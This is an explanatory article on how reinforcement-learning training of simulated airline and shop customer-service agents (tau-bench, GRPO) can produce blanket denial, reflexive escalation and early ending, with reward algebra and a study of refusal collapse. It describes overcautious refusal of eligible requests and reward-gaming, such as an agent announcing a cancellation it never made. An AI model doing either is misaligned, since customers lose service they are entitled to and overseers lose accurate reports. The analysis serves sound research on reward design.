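# Blanket denial, reflexive escalation and early ending of conversations in AI agents trained to follow policy

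## Simulated customer service and the three shortcuts

An AI customer service agent is a language model that talks with customers and can also act on the company's records, for example by looking up an order, changing an address or canceling a booking. The company gives the agent a policy document with rules on what it may do for a customer and under which conditions. Developers can train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model holds many practice conversations, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make conversations like the high-scoring ones more likely.

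An agent trained this way can pick up habits that protect its score without helping anybody. *Blanket denial* means refusing requests whether or not the policy document allows them. *Reflexive escalation* means handing a human cases that the agent was able and allowed to resolve. *Early ending* means closing the conversation, or declaring the task finished, before dealing with the customer's request. Each habit relies on an exit action, which frees the agent from attempting the task. Exit actions can be appropriate, since any competent human clerk refuses some requests and passes others on. Telling appropriate use from misuse requires knowing how a practice conversation runs and what its score measures.

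### One practice conversation from start to finish

The main example is τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for "Tool-Agent-User"), a test built at the company Sierra. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) sets up two imaginary businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read and change this database only through 13 tools, which are small programs it calls by name, and the customer cannot see it directly. Six of the tools can alter a record.

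The agent's instructions include the policy document. The tools enforce some of its rules by, for example, returning an error if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules without this check. The airline's baggage allowance depends on membership level and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

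A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. It follows a private brief that specifies who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. Yao and colleagues wrote each brief so that only one outcome is right under the policy document. The simulator receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. It opens the conversation, the agent replies or calls tools, and the exchange continues until the simulator produces a stop marker. A *rollout* is one complete dialogue, from the first message to the final score.

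The score is a product of two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and will settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The agent scores 1 if the return is the only change to the database and its replies include the two possible savings, 54.04 and 41.64. The steps it took don't affect the score, so, as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent could score 1 even if it breached the policy document by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

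The reward also includes no separate penalty for breaking the rules. A forbidden cancellation scores 0, the same as failing to make a permitted one. A trainer can add a violation penalty, λ, which is subtracted from the reward whenever the agent does something the policy document forbids.

Later versions kept this design and added to it. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools, such as one for switching off airplane mode. They also increased the kinds of check to five, from which each task selects some. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), who trained a voice agent on these tasks in *SpeechGym*, multiply the selected checks together, so failing any one of them gives a score of zero.

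In practice, the reward depends mostly on the final database. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the main reward for most tasks leaves out the checks on particular actions and on what the agent said. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the original τ-bench tasks and dropped the check on what the agent said because they found that it interfered with learning the right tool calls.

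### A ticket that may or may not be refundable

Yao and colleagues give an example from their simulated airline in which a customer wants to move a flight. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets, but because the booking is so recent, the agent offers to cancel it and book a new one. The customer asks only for the cancellation, and the agent cancels the booking.

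A slightly simpler customer will serve as the running example: someone with that same ticket who asks from the start to cancel it because their plans have changed. The clearest statement of the rules is in the airline policy document that Barres and colleagues use. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot help and must transfer. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of four things is true:

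- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

Cancelling a ticket automatically refunds it, so the agent may refund any ticket it is allowed to cancel. The cancellation tool doesn't check whether a cancellation is allowed and will cancel any reservation the agent specifies.

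Suppose first that the booking is 21 hours old, so the request is eligible. To handle it correctly, the agent gets the customer's user ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling. It then opens the record, checks the booking time, says what it is about to do, waits for a yes and calls the cancellation tool. The database ends up with one reservation marked as cancelled.

If the booking is instead 45 hours old, with no insurance and the flight still running, the request is ineligible. To refuse correctly, the agent does the same look-up, explains why it can't cancel, and leaves the record alone, even when the customer pushes back. In the τ²-bench airline tasks listed on Hugging Face, the agent has to keep refusing one customer who says she had been told she didn't need insurance and another who says the cancellation has already been approved.

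In the last variant, the customer has already flown the outbound leg. To transfer the customer correctly, the agent calls the transfer tool, then sends a fixed message asking the customer to hold for a human. The tool call changes no reservation. In τ²-bench, the simulator ends the dialogue and is instructed to produce a transfer marker once the agent has transferred the customer. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) uses a successor, τ³-bench, in which an episode also ends when the simulator produces a transfer, stop or "out of scope" marker, or after ten tool errors. The agent can therefore reliably get out of the conversation in two short steps. The simulation has no human colleague to receive the case. At a real company, that colleague's time would cost money, and they might ask why the case was transferred.

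For both the 45-hour booking and the half-flown trip, the correct final database is the one the episode started with. The database check therefore gives the same score to a well-explained refusal, a transfer, and a conversation in which the agent did nothing. For the 21-hour booking, all three score 0.

### When an exit becomes a shortcut

An agent prone to blanket denial refuses the customer in all three variants, and one that escalates reflexively transfers the customer in all three. Transferring is wrong even for the 45-hour booking, because under the policy document the agent must deny forbidden requests itself and transfer only requests outside the scope of its actions.

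Early ending is less simple, because it depends on who holds the switch. In τ-bench the simulated customer ends the dialogue, so the agent can only bring the end about indirectly. It has a fairly easy way to do so. The simulator cannot see tool calls, and an agent that announces a cancellation it never made may well get a satisfied customer and a stop marker. (The database check would catch this one.)

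In other set-ups, the agent can end the episode itself. Barres and colleagues also ran tasks without a customer, in which the agent works alone from a written ticket and signals when to stop. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), the episode ends only on a separate termination signal, so that a question to the customer can't end the trial before the customer receives it.

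Sometimes the simulated customer ends the conversation too early. The instructions in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) warn the customer that saying "yes, please do that" does not count as completion, because stopping then would cut the agent off before it could act. A count of early endings includes both these cases and those caused by the agent unless the two are separated.

For all three shortcuts, what makes an exit action degenerate is that the agent takes it regardless of the facts of the case. How often it does so settles very little. Of ten airline tasks in the Hugging Face listing, at least six test whether the agent holds back from something the policy document forbids, and an agent that declined something in six out of ten conversations there would be doing its job. The informative quantities are two conditional rates:

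$$P(\text{exit} \mid \text{eligible}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{exit} \mid \text{ineligible})$$

A good agent denies nearly all ineligible requests and almost no eligible ones, while an agent that has learned blanket denial denies nearly all of both. A test set made up entirely of ineligible requests can't distinguish the two agents, however large it is. To distinguish them, a tester can change one fact that affects eligibility, such as the booking time, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

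This also separates the shortcuts from plain inability. An agent that miscounts the hours between 18:00 and 15:00 the next day, and so refuses the 21-hour booking, has a fact wrong but still bases its decision on the facts as it understands them. The same agent would probably also cancel a ticket it shouldn't now and then. Failures of this sort were common in the models first tested. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Barres and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's success on the telephone tasks fell by 18 points when it had to talk a customer through the steps instead of using all the tools itself. A low score alone is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut.

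Transferring a customer out of honest uncertainty is different from escalating reflexively. Suppose the customer has insurance that covers health or weather reasons, but gives the reason for cancelling as "a family matter". The record doesn't settle the case, so a careful agent asks for more detail. If the answer is still unclear, a transfer may be the best it can do. If the customer explains that they are ill, the careful agent cancels, while one that escalates reflexively transfers them anyway.

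In a single transcript, it can be hard to tell a blanket denial from a refusal based on the customer's reservation. The look-ups help a little, since an agent that refuses before opening the reservation can't have used what is in it. But an agent that does open the reservation may still refuse regardless of what it finds there.

The answer key may also be wrong. Princeton HAL's evaluation page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, notes known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy document. Annotators working with Barres and colleagues read 100 conversations from the revised airline tasks and found simulator errors in 47, including 13 where the error made the task impossible to complete. Some refusals counted as failures in these data were probably correct.

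### How a score changes the model

In training, a rollout's score serves as its *reward*. "Policy" here also means the model's tendency to choose one action over another, which has nothing to do with the policy document. A *policy gradient* method adjusts that tendency. It calculates how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make one of the model's rollouts more likely, then moves them in that direction if the rollout did well and in the opposite direction if it did badly.

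"Well" needs a point of comparison. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method in most of the training work described here, gets one by running the same task several times. Zhao and colleagues use eight rollouts per task and cap each at 30 turns. Every rollout then receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. Take the 21-hour booking, and let the agent cancel correctly in two rollouts and refuse in the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two cancellations get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the six refusals about −0.58, so the update makes cancelling more likely on this task. A rollout's advantage applies to everything the agent wrote in it, the useful look-up as well as the final decision. Zhao and colleagues exclude the customer's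 messages and the tool results from the calculation, since the agent did not write them.

If all eight rollouts end in refusal, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. The advantages are also 0 when all eight succeed. GRPO can only reinforce a behaviour that appears in some rollouts but not others.

Fan and colleagues' voice agent failed so often at first that only 16% of its groups provided any training signal. They added 0.1 to a rollout's score for each tool call that worked and subtracted 0.1 for each that failed, which gave even failing rollouts different scores and raised the share to 99.6%. In *MemComposer*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a GRPO variant to train a helper model that picks past dialogues for a τ²-bench agent to consult. They discard groups in which every memory selection succeeded equally often, and keep sampling until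 the batch is full.

The training objective also includes a *KL anchor*, a term that penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible outputs. The objective subtracts β times the divergence between the model in training and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before training. If the reference copy would normally cancel an eligible ticket, the term penalises a model that has begun to refuse such requests, and a larger β increases the penalty.

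Trainers of service agents tend to set β low or leave the term out. Zhao and colleagues use 0.001. Xie and colleagues omit the term for their helper model, and Fan and colleagues set β to zero for the voice agent itself. Instead, they limit how much a single update can change the model and train only a small set of added parameters.

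## When refusing or transferring earns more than trying

Training tends to strengthen whatever behaviour scores best, so a developer needs to know which behaviour that is. It depends on how sure the agent is that a request is eligible. Suppose the insured customer gives "a family matter" as the reason for cancelling, and further questions don't settle whether the policy document allows it. The agent can cancel, refuse or transfer the customer, and comparing the expected rewards of these options takes only a little algebra.

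### The payoffs

Let q be the agent's probability that the request is eligible, and s the chance that it correctly executes an eligible request it attempts. The agent receives a reward of 1 for executing an eligible request correctly, 0 for executing it incorrectly, and −λ for acting on an ineligible request, where λ is the violation penalty. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) also defines its reward as task success minus λ times violations, but it counts every forbidden tool call as a separate violation.

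| What the agent does | Request is eligible | Request is ineligible | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts it | 1 with chance s, otherwise 0 | −λ | qs − λ(1 − q) |
| Refuses, where refusing always pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses, where a correct refusal pays 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |
| Transfers, where a transfer always pays t | t | t | t |

Refusal has two rows because graders score it differently. A typical question-answering test gives no credit for "I don't know", but an outcome grader, such as τ-bench's database check, gives full marks for a correct refusal.

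### Chow's rule

In the simplest version, refusing always pays 0 and the agent never botches an eligible request (s = 1). Attempting is then worth more than refusing when

$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty, the agent should try whenever it has any chance of success. With a penalty of 1, it should try only if that chance is above 0.5. The cutoff rises to 0.8 for a penalty of 4 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

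This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a recognition system should decline to classify something. In its usual form, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out, the loss is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and c for declining. The classifier should decline if its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. This agrees with the service agent's threshold. The agent's best outcome is 1 + λ above its worst and 1 above refusing, so c = 1/(1 + λ) and 1 − c = λ/(1 + λ). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 4. A classifier can then go ahead if it knows its answer is more than 80% likely to be right, without knowing whether the exact figure is 88% or 96%.

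A service agent therefore only needs to know whether q is above or below the threshold, but even that can be hard to judge. Chow assumed the probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. An agent that overestimates q will break the policy document more often than its threshold suggests. The rule also describes how a rational agent would act, and in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained by gradient steps can end up far from what the rule prescribes.

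### When a correct refusal earns a point

Under an outcome grader, refusing earns 1 − q on average. Attempting beats it when

$$qs - \lambda(1-q) > 1-q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda+s}$$

With λ = 2 and s = 0.6, the threshold is 3/3.6, or 0.83. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the "family matter" is an illness the insurance covers. Cancelling is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.08 and refusing is worth 0.20, so the agent refuses a customer who is probably entitled to the refund.

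Giving one point for a correct refusal has exactly the same effect on this choice as adding 1 to the penalty, because either way the agent scores 1 + λ less for acting on an ineligible request than for refusing it. The threshold is therefore fairly high even with no penalty. At λ = 0, it is about 0.63 for an agent with s = 0.6 and 0.5 for an agent that carries out every eligible request correctly. The second agent does whatever is more likely to be right.

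The agent should attempt the request when the odds that it is eligible, q/(1 − q), exceed (1 + λ)/s. At λ = 2 and s = 0.6, it needs odds of 5 to 1. Raising the agent's skill, s, to 0.9 lowers this to 3.3 to 1, while keeping s at 0.6 and raising λ to 10 increases it to about 18 to 1. Skill matters because the agent scores zero whether it botches an eligible request or wrongly refuses it, so an agent that often fails at the work has less to gain from trying.

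### Transfers at a fixed price

τ-bench scores a transfer like a refusal, but a developer who wants the agent to pass on doubtful cases might instead pay a fixed reward t for every transfer. Attempting then beats transferring when

$$q > \frac{t+\lambda}{s+\lambda}$$

At t = 0.2, with λ = 2 and s = 0.6 as before, the threshold is 2.2/2.6, or 0.85. If t is larger than s, the threshold is above 1, and the agent does best by transferring even requests it knows are eligible.

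With the same numbers and all three options available, the agent should refuse when q is below 0.80, transfer when it is between 0.80 and 0.85, and attempt when it is higher. Transferring is the best option for some values of q only if t is more than s/(1 + λ + s), which is 0.17 here and 0.05 at λ = 10. A small reward for transferring can therefore have no effect under a light penalty but lead the agent to transfer some cases once the developer increases the penalty.

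The next table gives the probability of eligibility above which attempting pays more than the exit named in each column.

| λ | Refusing pays 0, s = 1 | Correct refusal pays 1, s = 0.9 | Correct refusal pays 1, s = 0.6 | Transfer pays 0.2, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

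Rewarding an agent for refusing or transferring is closely related to penalising its mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that in question answering, a penalty of L per error creates the same incentive as a credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. With either a penalty of 3 or a credit of 0.75, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

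The closest experiment to a fixed transfer reward trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. They first trained the model on 5,000 worked examples. It then refused 1% of questions with no reward for abstaining, 24% with a reward of 0.2 and 44% with a reward of 0.8. At 0.8, 75% of its answers were correct, up from 56% with no abstention reward, but it answered fewer questions correctly overall (43%, down from 55%). These results roughly match the algebra. Without the worked examples, a reward of just 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions. The algebra doesn't predict this, because a rational agent would answer any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right, and the same model trained with no abstention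 reward got 49% right.

### A whole set of tasks

Now suppose the agent can't tell eligible requests from ineligible ones at all and has to treat every customer alike. Which habit pays then depends on the mix of tasks. In the tests that *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. These shares can stand in for the proportion of ineligible requests. (This is a simplification, since leaving the database alone can also be right when, for example, the correct step is a transfer.)

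That makes 62% of the airline requests eligible. With s = 0.6 and no violation penalty (λ = 0), an agent that attempts everything scores 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.37, slightly less than the 0.38 for an agent that refuses everything. The score for attempting everything falls to −0.01 at λ = 1 and −0.39 at λ = 2, while the score for refusing everything stays at 0.38.

Refusing everything can still score higher when the agent is more skilled. With s = 0.9, attempting everything scores 0.56 at λ = 0, but it falls behind refusing everything once λ passes 0.47. With flawless execution, it stays ahead only up to λ = 0.63. In the shop, where 94% of requests are eligible, attempting everything with s back at 0.6 scores 0.56 against 0.06 for refusing everything, and λ would have to exceed 8.4 to reverse the order. A developer who tunes the penalty on shop tasks and reuses it for the airline could make blanket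 denial the higher-scoring strategy there without noticing.

The proportion of requests that should be refused in a training set may also have little to do with the proportion at a real company. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses τ²-bench partly because it contains many tasks in which the correct response is to refuse. These tasks help check whether an agent follows the rules, but training on them also increases the reward an agent can earn by refusing everyone.

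Most agents can tell eligible requests from ineligible ones to some extent. An agent that always judged correctly would score 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 = 0.75 on the airline tasks whatever the penalty, because it would never incur one. But suppose the agent classifies 75% of requests correctly, eligible and ineligible alike, and λ is 2. When it judges a request eligible, it is right 83.0% of the time, just short of the 83.3% needed for trying to score better than refusing. Acting on its judgement therefore scores 0.374, slightly less than the 0.38 for refusing everybody. The same judgement would score 0.56 at λ = 0, and 80% accuracy would score 0.45 at λ = 2. A heavy penalty can thus remove the advantage of judging eligibility moderately well, which is how well an agent partway through training is likely to judge it.

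### Whether the agent or the payoffs are at fault

An agent that refuses at q = 0.8 is acting rationally under these payoffs. If it refuses too often, the payoffs may be wrong and should be checked against the real consequences.

In the running example, wrongly cancelling the 45-hour booking costs the airline a fare it was entitled to keep, and wrongly refusing to cancel the 21-hour booking costs the customer a similar fare. Yet with λ = 2, the first mistake puts the agent 3 points below the correct choice and the second puts it at most 1 point below. The refused customer has only three hours to try again before the 24-hour window closes, so the chance to retry is a weak justification for this difference. A developer who thinks the two mistakes are about equally bad should use a smaller λ or also penalize refusing eligible requests.

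Some refusals make no sense under any of these payoffs. Once the record shows that the request is allowed, q is 1, so attempting earns s and refusing earns 0, however large λ is. A heavy violation penalty therefore doesn't justify refusing the 21-hour cancellation after opening the reservation and reading the booking time correctly. Unless the reward also penalizes each turn, it doesn't justify refusing without opening the reservation either, because checking can only raise the agent's score. Something in the learning process must have produced the habit of refusing in these cases.

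### The case for penalising mistakes

Most of the argument for penalties comes from question answering. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. They also tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each error.

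Rewards can have the same effect during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards that don't penalise guessing often makes a model's confidence less accurate and its wrong answers more frequent in other areas. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in puzzles where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. Even when the prompt encouraged Qwen3-32B to say that it couldn't solve a puzzle, in 20% of cases it answered one it usually gets wrong, and in 3.4% it refused one it could usually solve. The researchers then trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error (λ = 1).

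Some exams for people also deduct marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of Kalai and colleagues' article, lists India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE as examples. Candidates usually know the deduction in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state it to models too. They don't propose one correct penalty, because inventing an elevator's capacity limit does more damage than inventing the meaning of an acronym. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models they tested scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. This is the same result as for the airline agent that attempts everything.

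The argument applies only partly to customer service. In question answering, "I don't know" never earns a point under plain accuracy, so without a penalty the threshold is 0. A service agent's refusal can be correct, and an outcome grader already gives it credit when it is, so the agent's threshold is at least 0.5 even without a penalty. A developer who copies a penalty of 3 from question answering, expecting a threshold of 0.75, will get 0.80 with an agent that executes perfectly and 0.87 with one that has s = 0.6.

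### How heavy the penalty should be

Heavy penalties make the most sense when a single violation is serious and can't be undone. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, consider agents that phone banks for customers, where a call outside business hours or without the required authentication has already happened by the time anyone scores it. Such violations may not affect whether the task succeeds, so a reward based on outcomes can't discourage them, just as τ-bench's database check doesn't detect a return that the customer never confirmed. In Li and Shi's command-line tests, a penalty for destructive commands cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't become passive. But it solved only around a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, and a more capable agent might respond differently.

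*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) offers some direct evidence from customer support. A judge scores how well each answer complies with the rules in the agent's instructions, and a low score cuts the reward by up to 60%. Adding this penalty reduced the agent's hallucination rate, which includes rule violations, from 26.7% to 17.2%. The penalty is mild by the standards of this section because it multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it. An answer that breaks every rule still earns 40% of the reward it would otherwise have received.

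*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) set a much higher penalty, λ = 10, for an assistant to financial advisers. The other parts of the reward add up to at most 3, so a perfect answer that breaks a regulation scores about −7, below every compliant answer. Liu found λ = 5 too weak and λ = 20 no better than 10. Any penalty above 3 would have ranked violations below compliant answers, so the ranking alone can't explain why 5 was too weak. In use, violations fell from 12% to 0.8%, but Liu credits this largely to a later stage of training on compliance officers' preferences.

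Requiring near-perfect compliance raises λ further. The guarantee in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) requires λ to be at least the maximum reward divided by the violation it tolerates, although the method uses a moderate fixed value in practice. With a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ would be 100, and a service agent with s = 0.6 would have to be 99.4% sure before acting. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) rejects penalties altogether, because an agent that can earn unlimited reward may gain more from some violation than it loses to the penalty. It proposes choosing the actions with the fewest expected violations first and considering reward only among those. Reward in customer service is capped, so unlimited reward is much less of a concern there. Refusing also never breaks a rule in the payoff table, so an agent that puts violations first would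 refuse whenever it had the slightest doubt.

Heavy penalties are therefore a problem even if violations matter as much as Liu or Li and Shi think, because each increase in λ also raises the certainty an agent needs before it will help, and exits are the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Li and Shi saw this on airline tasks modelled on τ-bench. They penalised breaches of generic rules, such as acting before confirming, on top of the usual outcome reward. Within a few training iterations, the agent stopped making the risky calls at all. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy document, with a penalty that they phased out early, avoided the collapse. But on average, neither version of those rules beat training on outcomes alone.

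## How training can drive a model to refuse everything

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps meant to raise the reward, but those steps can lead the model far from Chow's rule. Che and colleagues work out how a model can come to refuse even questions it would gain by answering. In their question-answering setting, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is the penalty for an error.

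### The choice to answer as a gate

Suppose the model first chooses whether to answer and only then writes the answer. It answers with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where v is a number the model computes from the question. Che and colleagues treat this choice as a gate, wide open when v is large and nearly shut when v is far below zero. If the model's answer would be right with probability q, answering is worth m = q − λ(1 − q) on average. A training step then changes v in proportion to

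$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where v₀ is the gate's value before training and β is the strength of the KL anchor. The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, which opens the gate if answering pays and closes it if not. The second is the anchor's pull back towards the starting value. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.05 when it answers 5% of the time, and 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand.

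The reward's push towards answering shrinks when a model almost never answers, because the model rarely produces an answer that could earn a point. More surprisingly, the anchor is also weak, even though developers add it to keep the model near its starting behaviour. The usual KL term averages over what the model does now, and a model that always refuses is only doing something the original model sometimes did. If the original refused 12% of the time, always refusing gives a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, so at β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.002 of a point. For a model that starts at this refusal rate, Che and colleagues calculate that refusing everything scores higher than the starting behaviour at any β below 0.116. Typical values lie between 0.001 and 0.05.

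An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied choices, fades in the same way. Computing the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the original model's outputs, would work better, but standard training doesn't do this. That version grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, so it keeps the probability slightly above zero.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

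The shrinking factor can't cause this damage alone. It slows the gate's movement without changing its direction, and Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own gate value, training would settle very close to Chow's rule. But real models use the same parameters for all questions, so training on one question also affects how the model handles the others.

When λ = 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.82. If the model is 25% accurate on four fifths of the training questions and 95% accurate on the rest, answering is worth −3.13 points on average for a hard question and +0.73 for an easy one. Answering everything therefore loses an average of 2.36 points per question. If the model can't yet tell hard questions from easy ones well, the quickest way to cut that loss is to lower the gate for every question, including the easy ones.

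Che and colleagues find that the collapse needs three conditions, and that removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models they analyse:

- Answering everything loses score on average, meaning that the model's overall accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The questions share a gate whose confidence signal has a limited range, so the gate can't quickly rise for easy questions while it falls for hard ones.
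- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

A developer watching the mean reward would probably mistake the collapse for progress. In the example, the reward climbs from −2.36 to 0 as the model stops answering. The best possible score, from answering only the easy questions, is about 0.15, so refusing everything achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, so the reward curve flattens just below zero, much as it would in a run that had converged. A separate plot of how often the model answers questions it is known to get right would reveal the problem.

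The model can eventually recover. The gate learns to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, and once most of the few questions the model still answers are easy, answering is rewarded on average and the gate starts to reopen. But the weight on the confidence signal grows only with the logarithm of training time, so recovery can take far longer than any practical training run.

### What GRPO adds

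A group in which every rollout refuses gives GRPO no training signal. The chance of such a group is (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a rollout answers and G is the group size. When the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight and 77.4% of groups of 256 consist entirely of refusals. Agent training has a similar problem. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that when agents navigate phone screens, the rollouts in a group often receive nearly identical rewards.

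Suppose one rollout out of eight answers the question and gets it wrong. The rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros, with a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.49, so the answer's advantage is −2.65. With λ = 1 the advantage would also be −2.65, because the deduction scales the numerator and the standard deviation equally and cancels. If the one answer were correct instead, its advantage would be +2.65. In general, the size of the lone answer's advantage is √(G − 1) for any λ.

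When answers are rare, GRPO therefore trains the model as if the penalty were 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 0.82 to 0.5. On a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the scoring rule favours refusing, but GRPO pushes the model towards answering while answers are rare. Once answers are common, the full penalty still applies and GRPO pushes the model towards refusing. The answer rate on such questions settles on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size, and hardly depends on the penalty.

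This milder effective penalty doesn't stop the model in the example from learning to refuse everything. If it answers easy and hard questions equally rarely, the push on each is proportional to 2q − 1, which is +0.9 for the easy fifth and −0.5 for the hard four fifths. The average is −0.22, so the model keeps learning to answer less often. Earlier in training, while a typical group still contains several answers, GRPO speeds up the collapse, with the remaining loss shrinking as 1/t² instead of 1/t.

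DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples replacements, but this does not prevent the collapse. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the update, so discarding them leaves the size and direction of the average push per rollout unchanged. The trainer just generates more rollouts per update. With groups of eight and an answer rate of one in a thousand, each update takes about 125 times as many rollouts and closes the gate further than an unfiltered update would. The anchor acts once per update, so its effect per rollout also becomes about 125 times weaker. The published version of DAPO drops the anchor. Che and colleagues conclude that repairing the collapse requires changing the score or the way the trainer computes advantages.

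### Tests on two language models

Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weight models from 2024, using short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. They restricted the first token of each response to one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and the "refuse" token ended the response immediately. This setup let them read the exact probability of answering from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

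The training mix was close to the example above. The model got 80% of the questions right 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. The training compared each rollout's reward with the average of the others and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation couldn't have caused the results.

On 500 easy questions held out from training, the smaller model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

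The control run is the most convincing evidence that losses on hard questions caused the silence on easy ones. It kept the same random draws and the same KL term but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median on the easy ones stayed at 1.000 at every check. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The control run's reward gradient at the same step was 108.

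The larger model had only one run. It began more cautiously, answering 51% of the questions it could answer when offered the option to refuse, compared with 91% without that option. It still collapsed by step 10, while its control run had climbed to a median of 0.93 by then. The larger model's median then stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps before recovering to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean probability at the end was only 0.65, so the model still left many easy questions unanswered. The smaller model never recovered in 8,000 steps. Recovery this late is of little practical use. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained their search agents for about 90 steps.

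The evidence on GRPO itself is more limited. Che and colleagues checked the predictions for GRPO by exact calculation and by training only a four-parameter gate on top of the frozen model. In these tests, changing λ made no difference once answers were rare, as predicted. The answer rate below which λ stopped mattering changed by a factor of 3.8 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted 4. They couldn't run the resampling comparison because uniform groups used up the sampling budget from the first step.

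### Training a confidence report instead

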